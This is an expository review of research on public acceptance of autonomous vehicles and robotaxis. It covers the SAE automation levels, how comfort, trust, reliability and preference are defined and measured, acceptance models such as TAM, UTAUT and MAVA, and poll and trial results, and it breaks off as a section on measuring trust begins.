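# User acceptance of autonomous vehicles: measuring comfort, trust, reliability and preference, and designing for them

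## What acceptance means and who has to give it

User acceptance of autonomous vehicles is people's willingness to ride in cars that drive themselves or to share the road with them. An autonomous vehicle (AV) does all the driving, at least within a set area or under set conditions. The AVs now on city streets in large numbers are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no driver on board. Studies of acceptance often examine four variables: comfort, trust, reliability and preference. These words have loose everyday meanings, so two research teams can use the same word for different things and appear to disagree about what the public thinks.

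### The driver, the passenger and the pedestrian

The usual terms for how much a car drives itself come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International that defines six levels. At Level 0, a human does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both while a human driver watches the road and steps in when necessary. Most people call Level 2 driver assistance, although SAE uses that name for Level 1. A Level 3 system does all the driving but may prompt the person at the wheel to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person as backup, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. It works only within its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as certain roads, speeds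 and weather. A Level 5 system has no such limits. The leading robotaxis are largely at Level 4, according to Deng and He's *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (2026).

The levels describe the role that designers intend for a person, regardless of what that person actually does. Someone who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver and is being negligent. The same behaviour is harmless in a robotaxi because the occupant is a passenger. The word "autonomous" remains common, although SAE International advises against it, partly because many such cars may depend on communication with outside systems.

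What people are asked to accept depends on their role. A Level 2 driver decides minute by minute how closely to supervise the car, and can err by trusting it too much or too little. A robotaxi passenger decides whether to get in, and after that decides little except whether to press a stop button. A pedestrian decides whether to step off the kerb in front of a car with nobody at the wheel. The SAE scheme has no role for the pedestrian, since its three actors are the user, the automation and the rest of the vehicle.

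Findings about one of these groups are weak evidence about the others, but researchers have often had little other evidence to use. *Acceptability and Acceptance of Connected Automated Vehicles* (Post, Veldstra and Ünal, 2021) reviewed the literature, found few studies of fully automated cars, and extrapolated from work on driver assistance and slow shuttles.

### Four meanings of acceptance

Psychologists distinguish "acceptability", a judgement made before any use, from "acceptance", which is what people think and do afterwards. Schade and Schlag proposed these terms in 2003. Merat, Madigan and Nordhoff (2017), in *Human Factors, User Requirements, and User Acceptance of Ride-Sharing in Automated Vehicles*, adopted the distinction and pointed out that acceptability need not lead to acceptance. Post and colleagues also adopted it, but conceded that most of the studies in their review measured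 acceptability, because few people had encountered an automated car, and most of those had done so in an experiment.

Attitude and intention are different, even though people can form both before use. A person can think robotaxis are a good idea without intending to ride in one or buy one. For example, someone might approve of robotaxis for a blind neighbour but plan to keep driving.

Similarly, people who have used a service may want to use it again without making it a habit. The European project CityMobil2 ran small driverless shuttles in several cities, and enjoyment had a large influence on whether riders wanted to use them again. But 79% of the respondents had ridden fewer than five times, and Merat and colleagues thought novelty probably explained part of enjoyment's influence. Only repeated use over months, at a real price, can show whether a service has become part of how someone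 travels.

Acceptance also includes toleration by people who never chose the car. Nordhoff (2020), in *User Acceptance of Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, concluded that acceptance depends on vulnerable road users as well as passengers. People who had ridden in an automated shuttle expected to be cautious about crossing in front of one, because they did not trust its behaviour and could not make eye contact with a driver.

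Toleration is hard to measure because most questions about acceptance are written for people riding in the car. *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance* (2023) offers a set of indicators meant for all road users, arranged as a pyramid of needs, but its comfort indicators include using travel time for leisure and reducing motion sickness, which a pedestrian would struggle to judge. Pedestrians also cannot decline the service, so their silence could mean that they approve, are resigned to the cars or haven't noticed them.

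### Comfort, trust, reliability and preference

Comfort is freedom from bodily discomfort and from unease during a ride. Hard braking acts on the body, whereas passing too close to a cyclist can alarm a passenger without jolting anyone. Studies of ordinary cars dealt mainly with seats, noise and vibration. *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving* lists other influences that affect comfort once the driver becomes a passenger, including apparent safety, feelings of control and the familiarity of the car's manoeuvres.

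Researchers have not agreed on a definition of comfort. In *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*, Peng, Horn and colleagues (2024) put the question to experts at a workshop. *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* repeats one definition of comfort as "a subjective, pleasant state of relaxation" that comes from confidence and apparently safe operation.

Defining comfort to include confidence builds some trust into it, so scores from a comfort questionnaire that asks about confidence will tend to correlate with trust scores however the car drove. Comfort overlaps just as closely with perceived safety. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, the questionnaire item most strongly associated with perceived safety was about feeling relaxed most of the time. The same answer could therefore count as comfort in one study and as perceived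 safety in another. It is better to ask about physical and mental comfort separately.

Trust is a person's attitude that the AV will look after their interests when they are uncertain and could come to harm. Reliance is acting on that attitude, for example by leaving the stop button alone. People who trust an AV more often rely on it more, but not always. Schaefer and Straub put 18 drivers in a simulated driverless vehicle, with and without a steering wheel and pedals, and gave them a red button to disengage the automation in both versions. The drivers pressed the button less when there was no steering wheel or pedals, so they relied on the vehicle more, but they did not necessarily trust it more. Merat and colleagues, who describe the experiment, wondered whether the button's colour had put people off pressing it because red suggests an emergency.

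Drivers can also have high trust in automation but use it selectively. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, an on-road study of Level 2 cars, drivers thought the automation made travel safer, yet they reported holding back from using it on hilly or winding roads and in heavy traffic. This is roughly what calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the vehicle can do, should look like. Confirming it would also require knowing how well the cars coped in those conditions.

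Perceived reliability is how dependably a person believes the AV performs. It differs from trust, though some definitions equate the two, because a passenger may believe that a car seldom fails and still be unwilling to risk being in it when it does. Perceived reliability also differs from the measured record. Baidu's chief executive, Li Yanhong, said in November 2026 that driverless taxis have a safety record about ten times as good as that of human drivers, as reported in 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had by then driven more than 390 million kilometres. Passengers cannot check such a claim from their own rides, and they judge reliability from a handful of those rides, some news stories and what friends say.

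Preference is what a person would choose over the alternatives. A stated preference is an answer to a question, and a revealed preference is a choice made with real money on a real journey. Revealed preference is better evidence, but a booking shows only that someone preferred that ride, at that fare, to whatever else was available at the time. The robotaxi users whom Deng and He interviewed first tried the service largely because it was cheap, because acquaintances recommended it, or out of curiosity. Their bookings do not show that they would prefer a robotaxi to a taxi at the same price.

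### One short trip

Suppose a woman books a robotaxi for two kilometres across town because it costs less than a taxi. The car is doing 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, when a man steps off the kerb to cross ahead of it. A car needs a steady deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*) to stop from speed *v* in distance *d*. The robotaxi can therefore stop without hitting the man by braking at about 1.5 metres per second squared from 40 metres away, or twice as hard, at about 3.1, from 20 metres away.

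Suppose an autonomous taxi brakes for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and the passenger lurches against her belt. This makes the ride less comfortable. Her trust will rise or fall depending on whether she concludes that the car stops for pedestrians or that it nearly failed to detect one. Her belief about its reliability shifts in the same direction, but the operator's crash record doesn't change, because there was no crash. The next morning it is raining and the fare is still low, so she books again. A researcher who had only the booking data would call the first ride a success, but one who had given her a comfort questionnaire at the kerb would not.

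The man who stepped into the road relied on the car to slow down, but he may never have trusted it, perhaps because he had not noticed that the driver's seat was empty. He jumped back when the car was 20 metres away and still at full speed. Nobody asked him to rate the car.

Earlier braking would have suited both of them here. But a car that slows for everyone standing near a kerb takes longer to arrive, and over-cautious driving was a prominent complaint among Deng and He's interviewees. A passenger who is comfortable and trusts the car completely may still choose a human driver because she is late.

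### Kinds of study and their blind spots

**Questionnaires** are cheap and can reach thousands of people in many countries. But as Merat and colleagues observed of the early online surveys, respondents who have never encountered an AV answer about a car they have imagined from the survey's wording and promotional videos. Experience does not correct this immediately. Nordhoff interviewed people after a real shuttle ride and found that they had idealised expectations of what the shuttle could do. Questionnaires at any stage also record what people say, which may differ from what they do later.

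**Driving simulators and virtual reality** let a researcher stage the same near miss for every participant, including events too dangerous to stage on a road. But trust is an attitude towards possible harm, and participants in a simulator cannot get hurt. A stationary simulator also cannot reproduce the forces of braking, so researchers can learn little from it about bodily comfort. It may be more useful for studying attitudes. Post and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Hartwich and colleagues in which ratings of trust and acceptance rose after a simulator drive and then held steady when the same people rode in an automated car on a test track. This is some evidence that simulator ratings apply to real cars, though a test track is also a protected place.

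In a **Wizard-of-Oz study**, a hidden human drives a car that participants believe is driving itself. Participants travel on a real road and feel real forces, but the driver is only imitating an automated car, and Deng and He object that this cannot faithfully reproduce how robotaxis drive. The method therefore suits questions about screens, voices and exits better than questions about braking. Samples tend to be small. One study by Meurer and colleagues had 33 rides from ten participants. Nordhoff tried a variant in which the shuttle was automated and the hidden person was a safety steward. This avoids the imitation but requires a working automated vehicle.

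Studying rides in a real service comes closest to measuring actual acceptance. Deng and He interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China and took 22 rides themselves in three cities. Some interviewees had taken only one ride, and one had taken more than a hundred. But all 18 were between 19 and 29 years old and had taken a robotaxi within the previous six months, so the study excluded anyone who had considered the service and refused it. Outside researchers also usually can't make an operator's cars brake later for half the passengers, so it is hard to tell what caused a good or bad ride. Nordhoff recommended following people over time and combining their answers with records of actual vehicle use, but for a commercial robotaxi, the operator holds those records.

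### From imagined cars to paid rides

In the first half of the 2010s the public had almost no AVs to ride in, so researchers surveyed opinion about imagined cars. In 2017 Merat and colleagues knew of only one study of acceptance among people who had experienced shared AVs.

The first riders came from shuttle trials. On a university campus in Lausanne, 181 users of a driverless shuttle filled in a questionnaire. Of these, 91% found it safe or very safe, but only 14% called the ride quality excellent, because the road surface was damaged and the shuttle controlled its speed poorly on slopes. People can therefore feel safe in a vehicle without finding the ride comfortable. These results are a limited guide to robotaxis because the shuttle ran at 12 km/h, and a collision at that speed is much less worrying.

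Paid robotaxis have since given researchers a far larger population to study. Apollo Go alone had accumulated 17 million rides by November 2025, according to Deng and He. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that the service covered 30 cities a year later. That count includes cities at different stages. For example, Apollo Go was carrying paying passengers without drivers in Dubai but was still testing in London and Hong Kong.

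Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has expanded the most in the United States. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*. Two weeks later it opened in Las Vegas with a few dozen vehicles. Amazon's Zoox had begun charging for rides there in August, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* (2026).

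Europe is further behind. Waymo had aimed to start commercial service in London in September but still had no permit in the middle of that month, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). In Germany, it planned to begin by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (Digital Journal, 2026).

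Launch dates matter when sampling riders, because a new service does not open to everyone at once. Waymo opened gradually in Denver, San Diego and Tampa after tens of thousands of people had signed up for access (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In San Diego and Tampa, the service did not open to everyone with the app until 14 October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). A survey of San Diego riders in September would therefore have reached people keen enough to sign up early.

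Pedestrians get no gradual introduction to robotaxis. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that in late October Waymo was adding that much service within a week, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Everyone who walks in those areas may now have to cross in front of a robotaxi, including people who would never ride in one.

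## Measuring acceptance with surveys, models and ride trials

A study of acceptance involves five decisions, best made in this order: which outcome to measure, whose answers to collect, how to word the questions, which model to fit to the answers, and how to check the answers against behaviour. Researchers who start with the model may simply adopt the ready-made questions that come with it. The best-known models use questions written for office software, which will produce neat-looking scores for a robotaxi whether or not they make sense there.

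### Choosing the outcome

In January 2026 the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults how willing they would be to ride in a fully driverless car if such cars were legal on British roads. Assuming the published percentages follow the order of the question, 23% were willing, 68% were unwilling and 9% did not know. Asked whether the law should allow driverless cars at all, 20% said yes, 62% said no and 18% did not know, twice the share who did not know whether they would ride in one.

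The figure is much lower when people choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 British adults which they would take if cost and convenience were equal. Only 6% chose the driverless taxi, and 85% chose the human driver. Both the 23% and the 6% are accurate poll results, so a robotaxi company and its opponents could each quote the one that suits them.

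In a survey about AVs, "safe" can mean safe from crashes or safe from other people. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9% considered AVs safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any mode of transport in the survey. But 23% rated them safe or very safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft rides with a human driver. A single question about whether robotaxis were "safe" would have combined these two judgments. The crash rating is also ambiguous, because the researchers could not tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or the human drivers around it.

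The most familiar American figures come from AAA, a motoring organisation that has polled the public about AVs every year since 2016. In January 2025 it interviewed more than 1,000 drivers, and 61% were afraid of riding in a self-driving vehicle, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). AAA reported that 13% would trust one, up from 9% a year earlier. It described the other 87% as sceptical, although about a quarter of all the drivers were unsure rather than afraid. Only 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, so some of the drivers who were afraid did not rule it out.

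In *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, Puma reports that 13% of respondents in the same poll thought the development of self-driving cars should be a priority. This share had fallen from 18% in 2022, even though trust was rising, and is easy to confuse with the 13% who would trust the car.

### Choosing whom to ask

AAA's poll leaves out people who do not drive, including blind people, for whom a robotaxi might be especially useful. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) narrows the group further, to licensed drivers aged 16 or over who were at least somewhat familiar with vehicle automation. Its data come from a yearly survey with a probability-based sample, meaning researchers select people at random rather than relying on volunteers.

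Over those six years, drivers increasingly preferred driver assistance such as Level 2, trusted it more and had fewer concerns about it. They also became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways, but less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars. Malfunction was their most common concern at every level of automation.

The fall in comfort with robotaxis may partly reflect who qualified for the analysis. If mainly enthusiasts were familiar with automation in 2019 and ordinary drivers had also become familiar with it by 2025, average comfort among familiar drivers would drop even if nobody had changed their mind. Surveying the same people each year would settle this, but the AAA Foundation kept only one response per household.

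Many surveys include only people who agree to answer, and few do. For *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (2025), Park, Kim and Moon approached 26,231 people in South Korea in July 2019. Of these, 3,973 took part and 2,000 finished, less than 8% of the people approached. Quotas made the 2,000 resemble the population in gender and region, but could not do the same for curiosity about self-driving cars.

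Sampling error is easier to calculate. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error for a percentage *p* is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the USC survey's 1,280 residents, that is at most 2.7 points either way. But only 5% of them, or about 64 people, had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the previous year. If half of those riders said they had enjoyed it, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.25/64), or about 12 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 38% to 62%.

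Weighting usually widens the margin of error. Pollsters give extra weight to answers from groups they have under-sampled, and unequal weights make a sample as imprecise as a smaller one. If weighting had the same effect as losing a third of the riders, the margin would grow from 12 points to 15. A 5-point margin before weighting would require about 384 riders. If 5% of residents are riders, finding that many means questioning roughly 7,700 residents, so researchers who want riders' opinions should recruit riders directly.

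The share of American drivers who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then dipped to 66% in 2024, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. By the same arithmetic, if AAA interviewed about 1,000 drivers each year, a difference of more than about 4 points between two years is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in 2023 was well above that threshold. The fall from 66% to 61% in 2025 was only just above it, and might not be statistically significant after accounting for weighting.

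### Wording the questions

*Assessing acceptance of electric automated vehicles after exposure* (Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues, 2019) surveyed people as they stepped out of small automated shuttles at the Charité hospital in Berlin. On a five-point agreement scale, riders averaged 3.96 for intending to use an AV if they had access to one, but 3.42 for planning to use one in the next months. Intentions apparently weaken when a question specifies a time frame.

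Riders also distinguished the shuttle from AVs in general. They averaged 3.64 for "I feel safe when using AVs", but 4.42 out of 5 for how safe they had felt on the ride. The shuttle had an operator on board and a top speed of 12 km/h, so riders had good reason to answer the two questions differently.

To measure acceptance, Zoellick and colleagues used nine word pairs that Van der Laan and colleagues published in 1997, including useful–useless and pleasant–unpleasant. Respondents mark one of five points between the words in each pair, scored from −2 to +2. Van der Laan's team designed the pairs to give separate scores for usefulness and satisfaction. In Berlin, however, the answers formed a single cluster, so riders who found the shuttle pleasant also tended to call it useful. The average score was about 1.2.

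Researchers usually check whether a set of questions hangs together with Cronbach's alpha:

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ*s*ᵢ²/*s*²)

Here *k* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ² is the variance of the answers to each question and *s*² is the variance of the total score. Alpha approaches 1 when the answers rise and fall together. The four Berlin questions about perceived safety had an alpha of only 0.64. When Zoellick and colleagues dropped a statement that using AVs requires increased attention, alpha rose to 0.69, presumably because people can pay close attention without feeling unsafe. A high alpha does not guarantee that the questions measure the right thing, since nine ways of asking whether a ride was pleasant would also produce a very high alpha.

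Respondents also need to know what the question is about. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2018) found that only 32.5% of people knew that fully self-driving vehicles would have no steering wheel. A definition at the start of the question helps, as does a "don't know" option, which one Berlin rider asked for. Checking the layout also helps. Four of the 125 Berlin respondents accounted for 55% of all missing answers, and most of them left the second page blank, probably because they never turned the sheet over.

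### From TAM to a pyramid of needs

Polls measure how many people accept AVs, and researchers use acceptance models to try to explain why. Most of these models are based on the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), which Fred Davis proposed in a 1985 doctoral thesis on information systems. In its usual form, two beliefs about a system, its perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, affect a person's attitude toward it. Attitude affects the intention to use the system, which in turn affects actual use. Perceived ease of use also affects perceived usefulness, because a system that takes less effort helps more. Perceived usefulness also affects intention directly, since people may use a helpful system that they dislike.

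Venkatesh and colleagues merged TAM with seven other models in 2003 to make the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). It has four boxes on the left:

- performance expectancy, or how much the technology would help
- effort expectancy, or how easy it would be to use
- social influence, or whether people who matter to the respondent favour using it
- facilitating conditions, or whether the respondent has the means and support to use it

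*A multi-level model on automated vehicle acceptance (MAVA)* (2019) describes all four factors as influencing intention. In the model, intention and facilitating conditions then influence actual use. Age, gender and experience moderate the effects on intention, making them stronger or weaker. A 2012 revision, UTAUT2, added enjoyment, value for money and habit.

These models fit a robotaxi imperfectly because effort expectancy suits a program that someone has to learn, and a passenger does not operate the car. Zoellick and colleagues left out ease of use for roughly this reason. It may also explain why some of the AV studies listed in *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance* found that ease of use had a positive effect on intention, while others found no effect.

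A more serious gap is that neither TAM nor UTAUT includes perceived safety or trust. Leaving them out is reasonable when studying a spreadsheet, but a vehicle could kill its user. Osswald and colleagues added perceived safety to UTAUT in their 2012 Car Technology Acceptance Model, and Choi and Ji later added trust and perceived risk to TAM.

Nordhoff's multi-level model, MAVA, describes the decision to use AVs in four stages: a person hears about or encounters AVs, forms an attitude, decides whether to use them, and acts on that decision. Its 28 factors are divided into two levels. The micro level covers differences between individuals, such as age, personality and travel habits. The meso level covers exposure to AVs and judgements of them, including safety, ease, enjoyment, other people's opinions, and perceived benefits and risks. Individual differences can influence these judgements directly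 or moderate their effects.

*Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance* orders such judgements in a pyramid of needs, with safety and trust at the bottom, followed by efficiency, comfort and pleasure, social influence, and well-being at the top. Higher needs are supposed to matter once the car has satisfied the lower ones. If that is right, a smoother ride will do little to increase acceptance among people who expect the car to crash. The order is still a hypothesis, and the questionnaire built on it needs validation. MAVA, which borrows the same idea from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, allows people to skip stages or go through several at once.

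MAVA is based on a review of 124 empirical studies, selected from 1,537 records. The review counted studies and did not pool their effects, so its percentages show how often researchers examined each factor, such as 28% for socio-demographic factors and only 6% for knowledge and experience of AVs. The review also dropped any factor that fewer than five studies had examined, including susceptibility to motion sickness, which could strongly affect whether someone rides again.

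A meta-analysis would estimate the strength of each arrow in a model by averaging effects from many studies, giving more weight to the larger ones. This works only if the studies measured the same thing. Adell sorted measures of acceptance into eight groups with 22 subgroups, ranging from satisfaction to actual use. Zoellick and colleagues note that two meta-analyses of trust in automation calculated effect sizes without defining trust. A pooled coefficient for "acceptance" across such studies would look precise, but it would be hard to tell what it measured.

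### Reading a path coefficient

Researchers usually test these diagrams with structural equation modelling (SEM). In one small example, *Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2020), 71 people rode for half an hour through Seoul or Daejeon in what appeared to be a robotaxi but was driven by a hidden human. They then rated the quality of four stages (calling the car, pick-up, travelling and drop-off) and reported their overall satisfaction, their intention to use robotaxis and the fare they would pay.

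SEM treats "experience" and "acceptance" as latent variables, which nobody can observe directly but which show up in people's answers. Write *E* for experience and *A* for acceptance. The model has three kinds of equation:

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*E* + error, for each of the four stage ratings

*y*ⱼ = μⱼ*A* + error, for satisfaction, intention and fare

*A* = γ*E* + error

The λs and μs are loadings, which show how closely each answer tracks its latent variable. The path coefficient γ is the number on the arrow from experience to acceptance. When every variable is standardised to a standard deviation of 1, the model implies a correlation of λᵢ × γ × μⱼ between any stage rating and any measure of acceptance. The software adjusts all the coefficients together until the implied correlations match those in the data as closely as possible.

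Lee and colleagues obtained γ = 0.81, which means that people whose experience was one standard deviation better scored 0.81 standard deviations higher on acceptance. Within the model, experience accounts for about 66% (0.81²) of the variation in acceptance. The travelling stage had a loading of 0.90 and overall satisfaction had one of 0.85, so the model implies a correlation of 0.90 × 0.81 × 0.85, or 0.62, between them. For calling the car (loading 0.62) and the fare people would pay (loading 0.28), the implied correlation is 0.62 × 0.81 × 0.28, or 0.14.

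None of this proves that better rides cause acceptance. The researchers chose the direction of the arrow in the model. Reversing it, so that people who already accept robotaxis rate their rides more highly, would fit the data equally well. A general enthusiasm for gadgets could also raise both ratings and acceptance. Lee and colleagues defined service quality as satisfaction with each stage and counted overall satisfaction as part of acceptance, so some of the 0.81 comes from people giving similar answers to similar questions.

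The model's fit should be checked before its coefficients are interpreted. A common measure is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is zero when the correlations implied by the model differ from the observed ones by no more than chance would produce. Lee and colleagues gave 0.08 as the upper limit and obtained 0.13, which they described as a slight deviation. That description seems generous, although RMSEA tends to run high in small models with small samples. A separate model of riders' emotions fitted better, with an RMSEA of 0.04. Its path coefficients to acceptance were 0.41 for finding the service new and ingenious, −0.36 for annoyance and −0.32 for apprehension. But Lee and colleagues tried versions with different numbers of emotional factors before settling on three, so the model needs testing on new riders.

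Overlapping questions also cause problems in larger models. Zoellick and colleagues expected their questionnaire to measure nine separate attitudes and emotions, but found seven clusters of answers. Perceived safety was hard to distinguish from trust and intention to use. If the answers cannot separate two concepts, the coefficient linking them means little. Researchers should therefore test whether the answers separate the concepts before modelling the relationships between them.

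### Checking the answers against behaviour

Surveys often use reported behaviour as a check, but people misreport even whether they have been in an AV. In *I have been in a driverless car… probably!*, Moran (2026) reported that 11.5% of 1,000 UK residents surveyed in March 2026 said they had ridden in a self-driving vehicle. Follow-up questions reduced this to 6%, because nearly half of those who said yes had been in something else.

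People who wrongly report having ridden in an autonomous vehicle distort any survey that compares riders with non-riders. Suppose real riders are 20 points more favourable than everyone else, and the mistaken riders think like everyone else. If only about half of the reported riders (6 of every 11.5) have really ridden, the group will appear about 10 points more favourable, which halves the apparent effect of experience. Asking where the ride took place, which company ran it and who was in the driver's seat will catch many of the errors.

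Stated intentions need to be checked against later behaviour. In June 2026 YouGov polled 1,053 Londoners for the city's government, the Greater London Authority, and 29% said they were likely to use autonomous passenger vehicles if these were available. London had no commercial robotaxi service at the time, so respondents were predicting their own behaviour. The pollsters could test these predictions by contacting the same people a year after a service opens and asking when they last took a ride or, with permission, checking their accounts. Without such a follow-up, the final step in TAM and UTAUT, that intention leads to actual use, remains an assumption.

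### Whether riding changes minds

Before the ride in Lee and colleagues' field test, 39% of participants said they would use robotaxis as soon as they were on the market, and the rest wanted to wait until robotaxis were safe enough. After the ride, 96% said they would use them right away. The other three participants (4%) had all been in more than one traffic accident and said that robotaxis would not be safe until after 2050.

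But the participants had just ridden for half an hour with a careful human driver, who avoided sudden braking to make the ride feel more like one in a robotaxi. They also believed that a safety guard was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. About three-quarters thought the car had driven itself the whole way, and the others thought the guard had helped. They therefore accepted a smooth, supervised ride. Lee and colleagues had also paid them by the hour, and 65% were in their twenties.

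*Passenger Comfort and Trust on First-time Use of a Shared Autonomous Shuttle*, by Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold, reports a British experiment with a vehicle that drove itself. In July 2018, 55 people rode around a disused airfield in a four-seat shuttle, with a safety steward and a researcher on board. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average trust in AVs rose from 6.79 before the rides to 7.84 afterwards. Given the variation between participants, the true average gain for people like them was probably between 0.6 and 1.5 points. Average comfort rose from 6.63 to 7.48, but this compares the comfort people expected with the comfort they felt, so it measures how far the rides exceeded their expectations rather than a change in attitude.

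Trust rose most among people who drove a car every day, from 6.59 to 8.30, compared with 7.00 to 7.39 for everyone else. Perhaps the idea of giving up the wheel worried drivers more than actually doing it. There were only 27 daily drivers and 28 others, so a larger study would need to test this.

Neither trial had a control group of similar people who answered both questionnaires without riding in between. Scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the vehicle, such as participants wanting to please friendly researchers, feeling relieved that the safety briefing is over, or having thought harder about AVs since the first questionnaire. Researchers can easily add a control group by recruiting everyone at once, choosing half of them at random to ride first, and having both halves answer the second questionnaire before the other half rides. The effect of riding is the difference between the two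 groups' changes in score.

Paddeu and colleagues did make a controlled comparison during the rides. Each person travelled at 8 km/h and 16 km/h, facing forwards and backwards at each speed, in an order that varied between pairs. Trust averaged 6.72 at the higher speed facing backwards, but between 8.34 and 8.74 in the other three combinations. Since the same people gave all four ratings, differences in personality cannot explain the gap. The comparison is much better evidence for the effects of speed and seating direction than the before-and-after scores are for the effect of riding.

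The Berlin trial cannot show whether the ride changed riders' views, because Zoellick and colleagues questioned them only afterwards. Its favourable scores also come from a selected group. The shuttles were an attraction at a science festival, where 535 visitors chose to ride and 125 of them (23%) filled in the questionnaire. Four researchers had 17 stops to cover and no fixed rule about whom to approach. Written comments were less favourable than the scores. None of the comments about how the shuttles drove were positive, and riders complained of slowness and jerky braking.

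Volunteer bias affects all three trials, since people who dread AVs rarely sign up to ride in one. Paddeu and colleagues recruited partly from people who had already taken part in research on automated vehicles, and about 70% of their sample was male. It is hard to predict how the reluctant majority would respond. Their scores have more room to rise, as the daily drivers' scores suggest, but a good ride may not persuade some of them, just as it did not persuade three of the Koreans. Researchers can at least give the first questionnaire to everyone who declines a ride, which would show how much these people differ from the volunteers.

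Other studies have mostly found similar results. MAVA's review describes a Swiss shuttle trial in which passengers' safety concerns disappeared after the ride, but also a study by Dekker that found no significant influence of experience on preferences. A supervised first ride probably makes a willing person more favourable. It is unclear how long this lasts, because these trials measured attitudes only on the day.

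### Age, gender and country

Younger people are generally more willing to ride. In AAA's 2025 poll, Millennials and members of Generation X were more likely than Baby Boomers to consider a self-driving car, and in Los Angeles County the users of driverless services were disproportionately young and university-educated. In several studies reviewed by Park and colleagues, younger or better-educated people were also more accepting, but in another, by Cho and Kim, women, older people and people who had been in car accidents were more positive.

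Differences between men and women depend on what the survey measures. A British survey by Hulse and colleagues found that self-driving cars appealed more to men. But when the USC researchers asked about harassment and crime, 21% of women rated driverless services safe, while 13% said the same of ride-hailing with a driver. A woman may think a robotaxi is more likely to crash than an Uber and still prefer the robotaxi late at night.

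Paddeu and colleagues found no link between age or gender and either trust or comfort, and Lee and colleagues dropped age and gender from their model because neither was significant. Small trials like these would usually miss a modest effect of age or gender, because with 55 people a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant.

Comfort with driverless cars differs between countries, but by less than headlines suggest. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to the question "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" On a scale from 0 to 10, 57% chose 3 or lower, which they classed as uncomfortable. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than average, and Americans were less comfortable. Concern was highest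 in the Philippines.

They then calculated how much of the variation lies between countries. The usual formula for their kind of model is σ²/(σ² + π²/3), where σ² is the variance between countries and π²/3, about 3.29, stands for the variance between individuals in the same country. The share was only 5% to 7% for driverless cars and the report's two other topics, robotic surgery and job losses. Two people from the same country therefore disagree almost as much as two people chosen from anywhere in the survey. Fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some of the differences between countries may be due to when each was surveyed.

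An older global survey, the 2021 World Risk Poll by Lloyd's Register Foundation, found that in every country, more people said they would not feel safe in a self-driving car than said they would. Denmark had the highest share who would feel safe, at 45%. Afghanistan was close behind at 44%, but that average hid one of the largest gaps between men and women. BusinessLIVE (2022) reported that 35% of people with post-secondary education would feel safe, against 25% of those with primary education or less. At each level of education, people with internet access were at least nine percentage points more likely to feel safe than people without it.

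An earlier YouGov poll found that 73% of Britons would feel uncomfortable as a passenger in a self-driving car, and that most would feel uncomfortable being around one. That 73% and the 68% who were unwilling to ride in January 2026 do not show a trend, because someone can be uncomfortable with a ride and still be willing to take it.

According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tend to believe that they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. In the June poll for the Greater London Authority, 42% of Londoners opposed autonomous passenger vehicles in the city and 29% supported them. Their most common worry, at 48%, was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies.

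## Measuring trust and checking whether it is warranted

A survey cannot settle whether Londoners are right to worry about how autonomous vehicles handle unexpected events, because that depends on the vehicles. To judge whether people trust a car too much or too little, researchers have to measure both that trust and what the car can do.

### Lee and See's account of trust

Most researchers use John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as an attitude held under uncertainty and risk. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) that someone who faces no uncertainty or risk has certainty and control, and so doesn't need trust.

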